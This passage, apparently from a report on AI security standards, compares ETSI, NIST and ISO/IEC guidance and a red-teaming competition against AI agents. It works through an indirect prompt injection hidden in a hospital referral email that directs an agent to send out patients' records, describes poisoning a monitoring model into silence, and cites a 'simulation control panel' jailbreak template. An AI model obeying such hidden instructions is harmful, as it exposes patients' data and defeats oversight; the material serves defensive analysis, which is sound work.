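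A better test would compare similar organisations that differed only in whether they were offered certification. Pye Tait Consulting could not match the two groups in its survey in detail, and its sample was not random because it recruited the certified group through the scheme's own network. A publicly supported programme later helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. The government could have run a better test by choosing these organisations by lottery from a larger pool, then comparing later incidents between those chosen and those not chosen.

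Cyber Essentials probably reduces harm from common attacks, but by an unknown amount that is almost certainly less than 92%. The AI standard, EN 304 223, may not do as well. Cyber Essentials consists of a few specific controls against attacks that have known remedies. EN 304 223 has 72 provisions, many about procedures, and covers some attacks that nobody knows how to stop. Its most reliable benefits will probably come from the familiar parts, such as limiting permissions and controlling access.

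Low take-up would also limit the benefit. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations had Cyber Essentials certification in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. About 31% of large private businesses were certified, compared with 0.2% of private businesses with fewer than ten employees. The number of certificates has since grown, with 37,298 basic certificates issued in the year to March 2025, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. Since contracts have been the most common reason for joining, the AI standard may also spread slowly until large buyers require it.

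### Process, agents and small firms

Critics often object that standards like this reward good paperwork. Under EN 304 223, a company could keep an inventory, train its staff, document its data and test its chatbot, and still release one that attackers could easily fool. In ETSI's defence, a fixed pass mark would quickly become outdated and might lead developers to train their models to resist only the attacks in the official test. Documents are also useful in practice, as the records of poisoned web pages show. But ETSI could have required developers to share their test results with operators without setting a pass mark. It only recommends this, so the council might have to choose a model without knowing how often attacks on it succeed.

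ETSI (2026) has promised a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary. It is due to cover deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright. Most of these concern what people do with a model's output, so the report may give little guidance on how well a chatbot should resist prompt injection.

The standard also offers little specific help with AI agents, which none of its provisions mention. The rule on permissions is useful for an agent that doesn't need access to anything dangerous. But an agent that pays suppliers' invoices needs permission to send money, so an attacker with a convincing false invoice can exploit a permission that the standard allows. A person could approve each large payment, but the provision on building in human oversight is only a recommendation. The companion guide defines agentic systems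 and "excessive agency", in which a system can act beyond its intended scope. Paying the false invoice would not count as excessive agency, because paying invoices is within the agent's intended scope.

Supporters of a general baseline can reply that it doesn't need to name every technology. Developers and operators must analyse threats to any AI system and consider the new risks when they change its settings. An experienced team that gave an agent access to a bank account would think of false invoices during this analysis, but the standard would give an inexperienced team little help.

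Small firms may find even a modest baseline expensive. Pye Tait Consulting estimates that Cyber Essentials, which has five groups of controls, costs an average of £1,894 for an organisation with fewer than ten employees and £31,459 for one with 250 or more. That is about £380 per person in a firm of five and about £31 per person in an organisation of 1,000. Nobody has published comparable figures for EN 304 223, but a firm would need time just to work out which of the standard's 72 provisions apply to it.

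ETSI has tried to reduce this burden with a free guide that includes examples for small shops and independent developers. A firm that rents a model can also leave much of the work on training data to the model's developer, but it must then investigate that developer's security. A firm of three people has little power to make a large AI company answer its questions. A trusted certificate would save each small customer from investigating the same supplier. Among Cyber Essentials users, 48% said they saved time on security checks when a potential supplier had the basic certificate, and 59% when it had Cyber Essentials Plus.

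## NIST's attack classification, risk profile and security controls

ETSI put the duties and safeguards for AI security into a single standard, while NIST spreads similar guidance over three sets of documents. Its taxonomy defines the ways people attack AI systems. Its Cyber AI Profile lists the results an organisation should aim for, such as knowing who is responsible for an AI system's actions. Its control overlays will list safeguards to put in place, such as limits on what the system can access. All three are voluntary for private organisations, and NIST has not finished the parts that deal with AI agents.

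A rural hospital with one IT technician might use an AI agent, built on a large language model, to handle referrals that local clinics send by email. The agent reads each email, looks up the patient's record, books an appointment and replies to the clinic. One referral might concern a real patient with knee pain but include another paragraph below the doctor's signature, in white text on a white background. The hidden paragraph says that, to complete the referral, the agent must collect the records of everyone admitted that week and send them to an address that looks like another clinic's. The agent cannot reliably distinguish this text from its legitimate instructions, so it may obey.

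### Classifying the attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the current edition of the taxonomy, dates from March 2025. It separates attacks on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from attacks on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It then sorts each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

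In NIST's classification, an attack happens at one of two stages, training or deployment. The attacker's goal may be to stop the system working (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or extract private information (privacy). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the system to do something its developer has forbidden, such as writing malicious code. An attacker's capabilities are what they can access or change. Someone who can edit web pages that a developer will copy has some control over training data, while an ordinary customer can only send the model questions.

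An attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing. An attacker who has a copy of a tumour-detecting model can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect its output, then slightly alter thousands of pixels in the most damaging directions. Without a copy, she can send the model many altered scans and study its outputs. She can also test altered scans on a similar model of her own, since images that cause errors in one model often cause errors in another.

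| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Mislabelled scans teach a model to miss tumours |
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of an input | Tiny changes to a scan hide a tumour |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Ability to query the model | An insurer works out that a patient's record was in the training data |
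| Model extraction | Deployment | Ability to query the model | A competitor copies a diagnostic model |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Ability to write to the system | A visitor talks a chatbot into revealing its confidential instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Control of something the system reads | Hidden text in a referral redirects an agent |

The email to the hospital is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015 in the taxonomy's index). It happens at deployment, and the attacker wants to extract private records. She needs no access to the model and may not know which one the hospital uses, because the agent fetches her text by itself.

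She could also use hidden text to attack availability, by making the agent fill the calendar with false bookings, or integrity, by making it delete an allergy from a record. If the hospital later retrained the agent on its old emails, this email could also poison the training data. Classification is useful because the repairs differ. The technician can stop a prompt injection by deleting the email and switching the agent off, but neither step would repair a poisoned model.

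The 2025 edition gave agents only a short section. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), for comment. It was written by a team from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and Britain's AI Security Institute. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and defences against them, and has a separate index of these attacks.

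An index lets people who never meet refer to the same attack. The hospital's supplier could report by number an attack it had tested the agent against, and the hospital could check whether its safeguards covered it. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 and may change the numbers, so it would be wise to wait before writing them into a contract.

### Why no defence is complete

When NIST published the first edition in January 2024, it warned that nobody had a foolproof defence. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reported a similar warning with the second edition, that all models are vulnerable and defences are still developing.

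Even the better defences have drawbacks. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model with altered inputs during training and teach it the right answer for each one. This makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computing and tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a model that finds slightly more tumours and one that is harder to fool. If no one has any reason to tamper with its scans, the more accurate model is probably the better choice.

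Another defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. This mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the result. But the guarantee depends on measuring the size of a change, which makes sense for pixels but very little sense for an email, where adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

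Vassilev and colleagues do not think that training a model to ignore hidden instructions, or filtering them out, gives complete protection against indirect prompt injection. Like David C of the NCSC, they advise designers to assume that an attack can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. One design they suggest uses several models with different permissions. In the hospital, one model could read the email and pass on only the patient's number, the clinic and the appointment type to a second model, which would make the booking with no access to the email.

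In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it believes supports monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) contains what appears to be the same argument. It starts from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem which states that no fixed procedure for checking truths can establish all of them. The paper treats a set of guardrails, the filters and rules around a model, as such a procedure and concludes that, whatever set a developer chooses, some prompt will get past it.

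The theorem is a good reason to distrust a supplier who promises perfect protection, but it gives little help in choosing between imperfect products. It shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it, and that time can differ enormously between products. Updating the guardrails helps against known attacks, but the updated set will also have a gap. The theorem also doesn't measure the harm that a successful prompt could do, which the hospital can control much more. For example, an agent with no connection to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, whatever instructions an email contains.

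### From attacks to outcomes

The Cyber AI Profile is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide for organisations of any kind. The framework has six functions: Govern (setting responsibilities and how much risk to accept), Identify (knowing the organisation's systems and weaknesses), Protect (putting safeguards in place), Detect (watching for attacks), Respond (reacting to them) and Recover (returning to normal work). Together they contain 106 outcomes, each of which describes a result, such as containing incidents, and leaves the method to the organisation.

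*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's outcomes and adds advice about AI in three focus areas: protecting the organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

The hospital's email involves all three. Protecting the agent itself falls under Secure. The attacker may have used a chatbot to write a convincing referral in correct medical language, which falls under Thwart. Under Defend, the hospital might also buy an AI filter that checks incoming mail for hidden instructions, but the attacker could try to fool the filter too, since it would read the same hostile text as the agent.

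Megas and colleagues describe another way a defensive AI tool can fail. Suppose a model monitors a network and keeps learning from each day's activity. An attacker finds out what sets off its alarm and does it repeatedly without damaging anything. The staff dismiss each alarm, the model learns that this behaviour is harmless, and it stops warning them. The attacker can then do the same thing in a real attack. Under the taxonomy, this is data poisoning, carried out through ordinary use of the network. The remedies are to check the data before the model learns from it or to switch off continuous learning.

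The table shows outcomes from the framework that matter for the referral agent.

| Function | Outcome | What it could mean for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV.RR-02: security roles and authority are clear | A named manager answers for what the agent does |
| Govern | GV.OC-05: the organisation knows what it depends on | Staff can process referrals by hand if the agent is off |
| Govern | GV.SC-07: it tracks the risks from suppliers | The hospital asks how the supplier tests for prompt injection, and asks again after each big update |
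| Identify | ID.AM-03: it has a map of permitted data flows | The map includes every system the agent can reach |
| Protect | PR.AA-05: access follows the principle of least privilege | The agent can open only the record it needs |
| Detect | DE.CM-09: it monitors software for harmful events | An alarm sounds if one referral leads the agent to open 50 records |
| Respond | RS.MI-01: it contains incidents | The technician can cut off the agent in minutes |
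| Recover | RC.RP-05: it checks and restores affected systems | Staff check the day's bookings before restarting the agent |

Megas and colleagues recommend sorting network traffic into four groups: traffic from people inside the organisation, from ordinary automatic processes, from AI tools, and from outside. If the hospital did this, the technician could see how the agent normally behaves. An agent that usually sends short replies to a dozen clinics would stand out if it sent a large file to a new address.

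### How the priorities work

Few organisations can work on 106 outcomes at once, so each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area. A 1 means high priority, a 2 means moderate, and a 3 means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, based on observation and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust them.

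In the Govern function, 6 of the 31 outcomes have a priority of 1 for securing AI, 10 have a priority of 2 and 15 have a priority of 3. For 18 of the 31, the advice on securing AI includes the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". If an organisation has a working security programme, much of what it already does will also protect its AI systems. The advice is less useful to the rural hospital, because the profile assumes that such a programme exists, and a hospital with one technician may not have much of one.

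Some of the ratings are hard to understand. For securing AI, knowing what the organisation depends on, tracking suppliers' risks and mapping data flows are all rated 1, which seems right for the referral agent. But deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system is rated only 3, although the same outcome is rated 1 when the AI is a defensive tool, such as one that blocks suspicious connections by itself. An agent that books patients and opens medical records can do at least as much harm, so the hospital should probably ignore this 3 and name a responsible manager at once.

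A high rating also doesn't guarantee detailed advice. Supplier risk is one of the top priorities, but Megas and colleagues write that the methods for securing AI are largely the same as for any other system. A hospital that rents its agent would still have to work out what to ask the supplier. It could start with the taxonomy's list of attacks and ask which ones the supplier has tested, when, and with what results.

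### What critics wanted changed

NIST discussed the draft at a public workshop on 14 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes, including the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent AI terminology, and calls for more specific guidance with worked use cases.

The worry about stability is reasonable, because the profile cites the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST is already revising. If NIST updates the profile every time the taxonomy changes, organisations will have to keep redoing their plans. If it doesn't, the references will lead to old descriptions of attacks. NIST could reduce the problem by keeping the outcomes fixed and publishing the AI advice separately in a form that is easy to update. It asked readers whether they would prefer a spreadsheet or an online tool to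 the draft's printed tables.

Participants also had good reason to want consistent terms. Megas and colleagues leave AI undefined so that the profile will stay useful as the technology changes, and their examples include chatbots, search engines and expert systems. An expert system, which follows rules that people wrote, isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. A hospital that counts every such program as AI might spend weeks on systems that present none of the new risks, leaving less time for its agent.

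The request for use cases probably matters most to small organisations. A large bank's security team can turn an outcome such as "communicate the limits of the AI system" into a procedure, but a small hospital's technician would get more help from two pages on an agent that reads email, even if they covered only a tenth of the outcomes.

A month earlier, Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, had raised another objection. She told SiliconANGLE (2025) that in some systems AI sets the parameters of other AI, so people cannot control them as predictably as some of NIST's guidance suggests. She still called the draft great guidance for people without much expertise in AI security. The two remarks are consistent, since beginners are less likely to run such systems.

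The profile has progressed slowly since then. NIST said in December 2025 that more than 6,500 people had joined the community advising on it, and that an initial public draft would follow in 2026. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. The project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and has only the preliminary draft. NIST will need another round of comments on the initial public draft before it can publish a final text.

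### From outcomes to controls

A technician given an outcome such as "the agent can open only the record it needs" must still decide what to install. To help with this, NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of around a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements. Federal agencies must use it for their civilian systems, while a private hospital can choose to. The profile refers to these controls by number. For the map of data flows, it lists six, including AC-04, which requires a system to enforce rules about where information may go.

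The catalogue is too long and too general to apply in full to an AI system. NIST is therefore writing control overlays, which pick out the relevant controls and explain how to apply them. NIST's August 2025 announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, proposed use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The digital health publication DHInsights gives office assistants and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The hospital's referral agent would also be a single agent.

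NIST (2026) outlines how to write an overlay. Drafters first match the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. They then mark the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailor the selected controls to the use case. Even marked controls, such as least privilege, can get extra advice on how to apply them to AI. Each entry will include the index number of the attack it addresses, so a technician who has identified an attack as NISTAML.015 could search for that number to find the safeguards against it.

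NIST's January 2026 outline covers only predictive AI, using the examples of a system that forecasts when machines will break down and another that screens job applicants' CVs. It contains 11 sample controls and suggests 48 possible additions. For the 11 samples, NIST planned to add explanations and, in one case, a recommended setting, but not to change what any control requires. The existing catalogue of controls may therefore already contain most of the safeguards that AI systems need, though NIST asked readers whether it should add new ones.

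NIST intended to publish full drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In May, NIST (2026) still planned a volume on agents, IR 8605D, the last in the series. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had only the concept paper and the predictive AI outline when NIST updated it on 20 October, and the full drafts do not appear to have come out since. Leaving agents until last looks unfortunate because agents that read email are already in use, although predictive AI is simpler and gives NIST a chance to test its method.

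Meanwhile, the hospital can use controls from the outline. The table lists five that would help against the referral email, and how an attacker might get around each.

| Control | How the hospital could use it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06: least privilege | The records system lets the agent open only the patient named in the current referral | Misuse of that patient's record |
| SI-10(05): trusted sources and approved formats | The agent accepts referrals only from registered clinics, on a fixed form | An email from a registered clinic's hijacked account |
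| SI-15: output filtering | A separate program blocks replies that contain another patient's details | Details that the agent has reworded or encoded |
| SC-07(10): prevention of data theft | The mail server refuses to send the agent's messages to unknown addresses | Data sent to a hijacked clinic account |
| AU-06: review of logs | The technician checks each week what the agent opened and sent | Harm done before the check |

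Least privilege is probably the most valuable of these, because it works even when the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The hidden text can make the agent request every record from that week, but the records system will reject the request. This requires an ordinary program to control which record the agent may open. If the agent could grant itself permission, the attacker could instruct it to do so.

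The name of a control can also be misleading. One of NIST's samples, SI-03(08), "Detect Unauthorized Commands", concerns commands to a computer's operating system in the catalogue, though its name suggests it would suit a hijacked agent. When such an agent opens a record and sends an email, it is using tools that the hospital gave it, so its commands would not look unauthorised. An overlay for agents could explain the difference, which would keep a hospital from relying on the wrong control.

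Cost may be a bigger obstacle. NIST assumes anyone using the overlays has already implemented the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a set of nearly 300 controls and enhancements for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Few hospitals with a single technician could implement them all. The agent's supplier could do part of the work once for all its customers, for example by selling the agent with outgoing mail limited to registered clinics. The hospital would still have to keep the list of clinics current and investigate alarms.

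### The risk that remains

With all five controls in place, the original attack would probably fail. The email came from an unknown sender, the agent would not be able to open the other records, and the mail server would not send them to the false address. Multiplying the protections' failure rates gives the overall risk only if the protections work independently. Suppose that the check on senders stops 90% of attacks, the model ignores 95% of the hidden instructions that reach it, and the mail server blocks 90% of the stolen data. If the three were independent, one attack in 2,000 would succeed (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005).

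But an attacker who has hijacked a registered clinic's email account gets past two of these protections, because the hospital trusts the clinic as both a sender and a recipient. Only the model's own resistance is left, and one attack in 20 would succeed. These figures are invented, and success rates vary between real agents, but the hundredfold difference shows how misleading it can be to count safeguards. For each pair of safeguards, the hospital should check whether a single failure would defeat both.

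Least privilege would still limit the loss to one patient per successful email, but an attacker could send 200 referrals naming 200 patients. To prevent this, the hospital could limit how many referrals it accepts from a clinic in a day, or telephone the clinic when the number suddenly rises.

Some attacks would not require the agent to do anything forbidden. If the agent also decided which referrals were urgent, a clinic could try to get its patients seen sooner by hiding a line in each email telling the agent to mark the referral urgent. None of the five controls would block this, because the sender is genuine, the agent opens only the right record, and nothing leaves the hospital. Other patients would wait longer as a result. Fixed rules could send certain referrals, such as those for suspected cancer, straight to a nurse. The hospital could also have a nurse read a random sample of the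 emails and compare her decisions with the agent's.

A stricter hospital might have a nurse approve everything the agent does. This would stop many attacks if she read the original email and not just the agent's summary. But after 60 correct summaries in a row, she may approve the next without much thought, and reading every email carefully would take up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Approval makes more sense for actions that are rare and could cause harm, such as sending a record to a clinic that has never received one before.

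If an attack succeeds, the hospital has to work out what happened. The log will be much less useful if the agent signs in under a nurse's name, since nobody could tell which of them opened a record. NIST (2026) included a separate project on agent identities at its January workshop. The technician would also need to keep the email and the agent's record of its actions, because running the same email again might produce a different result.

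It may be unclear who should do the rest. The hospital can see which records the agent opened, the supplier can see how its software passed the email to the model, and only the model's developer can make the model more resistant. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response, collecting evidence, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. Until that work is done, it would help if the hospital's contract with the supplier specified whom to call, how quickly they must answer and how long the supplier will keep the logs.

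## How reliability and robustness are defined and tested

A good contract specifies whom the hospital should call after an attack, but before signing one, the hospital would also want to know how often the referral agent fails and under what conditions. Three ISO/IEC standards are relevant. ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to test the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 25059 names the qualities an AI system can have, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. None of them sets a minimum score for the agent, so the hospital has to judge a supplier's test results for itself.

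| Standard | Subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests | First edition, March 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | First edition, August 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | None yet; draft of December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | First edition, June 2023; second edition in draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | First edition, December 2023 |

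National bodies finished voting on the new edition of 25059 in March 2026. Voting on 24029-3 had closed by the end of April, according to ISO/IEC. Neither text appears to have been published since.

### What the words mean

NIST defines reliability as doing what users require without failing, which is hard to test as a whole. ISO/IEC 25059 breaks it into parts. In CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European text of the draft second edition, these are faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. An agent that books appointments from clinics' referrals is faultless if it makes no mistakes in normal operation, and available if it is running when a clinic sends an email at night. It is fault tolerant if it keeps working when the calendar server fails, and recoverable if the bookings are still there after a crash. It is robust if it books the right appointment even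 when a clinic sends a crooked scan instead of a typed letter.

Formally, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct results "under any circumstances". No AI system does this completely, and CEN notes that systems using machine learning don't usually give correct results in every circumstance. A supplier can therefore claim only some degree of robustness, and the buyer has to ask how much and against what.

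ISO/IEC 25059 is mainly useful as a checklist. A hospital drafting a contract might see from the list that it had asked about availability but not recovery. The measures for each quality are in a companion document, 25058, which ISO/IEC is revising. European standards bodies adopted the first edition of 25059 unchanged in August 2024; ISO/IEC (2024) is the European text. The second edition will add a model for AI services and include environmental sustainability as a quality.

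Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness in almost the same way but warns against vague goals. "Robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague because a network could completely meet or completely fail this goal depending on which inputs the tester picks. The goal has to specify the kind of input and the measure of success.

The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes unusual conditions within a system's intended use from those outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. The intended use includes background noise and technical terms borrowed from English, but not Austrian German. Testing the system on Austrian speakers can still show users in Austria what to expect.

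### Statistical, formal and empirical tests

ISO/IEC recommends that testers agree on goals and measures, write a test plan, run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and only then decide whether the system is robust enough. The order matters because a tester who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the system look robust.

Statistical methods compare a system's performance in normal and altered conditions. Suppose the hospital's tumour model is right on 94% of ordinary scans and 91% of scans with added noise. If the hospital had decided beforehand to accept a drop of up to five percentage points, the model passes with a drop of three. The drop doesn't measure how accurate the model was to begin with, because a program that tossed a coin for each scan would be about as accurate on noisy scans as on ordinary ones.

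The draft of Part 3 requires testers to examine each kind of change separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. The testing workload grows quickly, since ten kinds of change make 45 pairs. A supplier who modifies a model to run on different hardware should also retest it, because differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can affect robustness.

Testers can run some statistical tests without knowing the right answer. They can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence, or add a random web address at the end, and see whether the output changes. ISO/IEC calls a system stable if its output stays the same. These tests take little effort because software can produce thousands of altered sentences. However, a stable system may give the same wrong answer every time.

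Formal methods use mathematical proof. ISO/IEC (2023, Part 2) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph as a car. A tester might want to know whether rotating the photograph by any angle up to five degrees changes the label. There are infinitely many such angles, so no series of tests can cover them all. A formal tool instead analyses the network's calculations for the whole range at once. It may prove that the label never changes, find an angle at which it does, or fail to reach a conclusion.

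A proof of this kind covers only the one photograph, while a global proof covers every possible input. Global proofs are easier to formulate when each input has a clear meaning, such as the readings in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

Robustness is even harder to establish for language than for images, because the number of valid English sentences is infinite. The number of possible images of a given size is finite, though for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels it has more than 72,000 digits. A tester can limit sentence length and allow only certain changes, such as replacing a word with a listed synonym, but a proof that covers only those replacements does not show that the system can withstand an attacker who adds a paragraph.

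Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement. The hospital might run the referral agent beside its human staff for a month and have a nurse compare the bookings. This could expose problems nobody thought to include in a test set, such as a clinic that always writes dates in the American order. But another nurse might judge the same bookings differently, which is one reason ISO/IEC advises combining these trials with statistical tests.

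### Robust accuracy

For a model that classifies things, robust accuracy is a stricter measure than the average drop in performance. It is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = inputs handled correctly under every allowed change ÷ all test inputs

For robust accuracy, an input counts as a failure if even one allowed change to it produces a wrong answer. Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed change, so robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy.

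For example, a tester might check a model on 1,000 scans, allowing brightness to vary by up to 10%. The model is right about 940 of the unaltered scans, so its ordinary accuracy is 94%. The tester then searches for permitted brightness changes that make the model wrong and finds one for 60 of those 940 scans, so robust accuracy is at most 88%. A formal tool proves that the model is right about 820 scans at every permitted brightness, so robust accuracy is at least 82%. For the remaining 60 scans, the tester finds no harmful change and the tool finds no proof.

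Attacks can only set an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, which a more skilful attacker may lower, while proofs can set a lower limit. Useful proofs are rarely available for large language models, so a supplier's figure usually depends on how hard the testers tried. It also depends on the input changes they allowed, because a model that tolerates a 10% change in brightness may fail at 15%.

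### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a supplier tries 300 attacks on its agent and all of them fail. The agent's true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough for 300 attempts to have missed it. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

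This gives 0.99% for 300 tests, and it is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The supplier can say that 300 tests without a successful attack would have been unlikely if the failure rate were above about 1%, but it can't say that attacks never work.

An attacker can try more than once, and an attack that works with probability p succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634). An agent could therefore pass 300 tests without a failure and still probably be defeated by an attacker who tries 100 times.

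| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

To keep the last column to 5%, the supplier would need about 5,800 clean tests, or 58 for each attempt it expects from the attacker. Software can run that many tests, but making them independent would be difficult.

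If the supplier wrote 10 attacks and reworded each one 30 times, it would also have 300 tests. In the extreme case, where all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, these would provide only as much information as 10 tests, and the upper bound would be 26% rather than 1%. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what attackers will do. If the supplier tested only in English and an attacker writes in Welsh, the 300 results may be almost irrelevant.

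### The agent-hijacking competition

The best public data on hijacked agents come from a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with the British and American government testing institutes and several large AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models over three weeks.

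In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job, and the contestant wrote part of something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The contestant wrote the text of a marketing email that had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

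Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the account by the American institute CAISI, confirms that every model was successfully attacked at least once but stresses how sharply the models differed. The table compares the most and least resistant models, and its last row applies the formula for repeated attempts.

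| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 collected attacks, run again later | 2.5% | 45% |
| Chance of at least one success in 10 independent tries | 5% | 59% |

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a criminal would usually have to guess. But the rates leave out harmful attacks that the agent revealed in its reply, and these still matter: a hospital whose record is stolen suffers a serious loss even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply revealed the attack in roughly half of those.

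The comparison between models is also not perfectly fair, because most ran with extended reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it on. In the later reruns, 30% of attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2 succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so the setting can matter. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success correlated only weakly (−0.31) with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

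These models were from 2025. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which Gray Swan added for the reruns, compared with 45% against its predecessor. Part of that difference may be because contestants had designed some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held the competition again in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

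An earlier Gray Swan contest had a similar overall success rate, a little over 3%. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues counted over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Comparing the two rates gives only weak evidence about progress because the models, tasks and rules all differed.

### Attacks that share a weakness

The competition also shows that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. One contestant used a template to tell the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks of this type, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Success in one scenario made success in the next much more likely. A tester who hadn't thought of this trick could have run hundreds of other attacks without seeing a failure.

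The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model tested 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A supplier that tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore see every attack fail and still have almost no evidence that the model is robust.

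An average rate can also mislead in the other direction. If a model's 1% average comes entirely from one scenario in 50, where attacks work half the time, an attacker who makes 100 tries in a randomly chosen scenario has about a 2% chance of succeeding, far less than the 63% in the formula. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak will probably succeed within a few tries. The hospital should therefore ask for results on email referrals rather than an average that includes online shopping and home automation.

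Finding no successful attack in a scenario is also weak evidence of robustness. Contestants found none against Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 320. Even if those attempts were independent, 320 failed attacks would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.9% for the model.

### Repeating the same task

Because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random, an agent can do a task correctly once and fail the identical task the next time. Dziemian and colleagues got a rough measure of this effect by rerunning the collected attacks on the same models against which they had first succeeded. Many failed the second time. The repeat success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or more, similar to that of several weaker models.

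Some of this drop comes from how the attacks entered the collection. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and the contestant would then submit it, but it would probably fail on a rerun. The collection therefore contains some attacks that succeeded by luck and others that work nearly every time.

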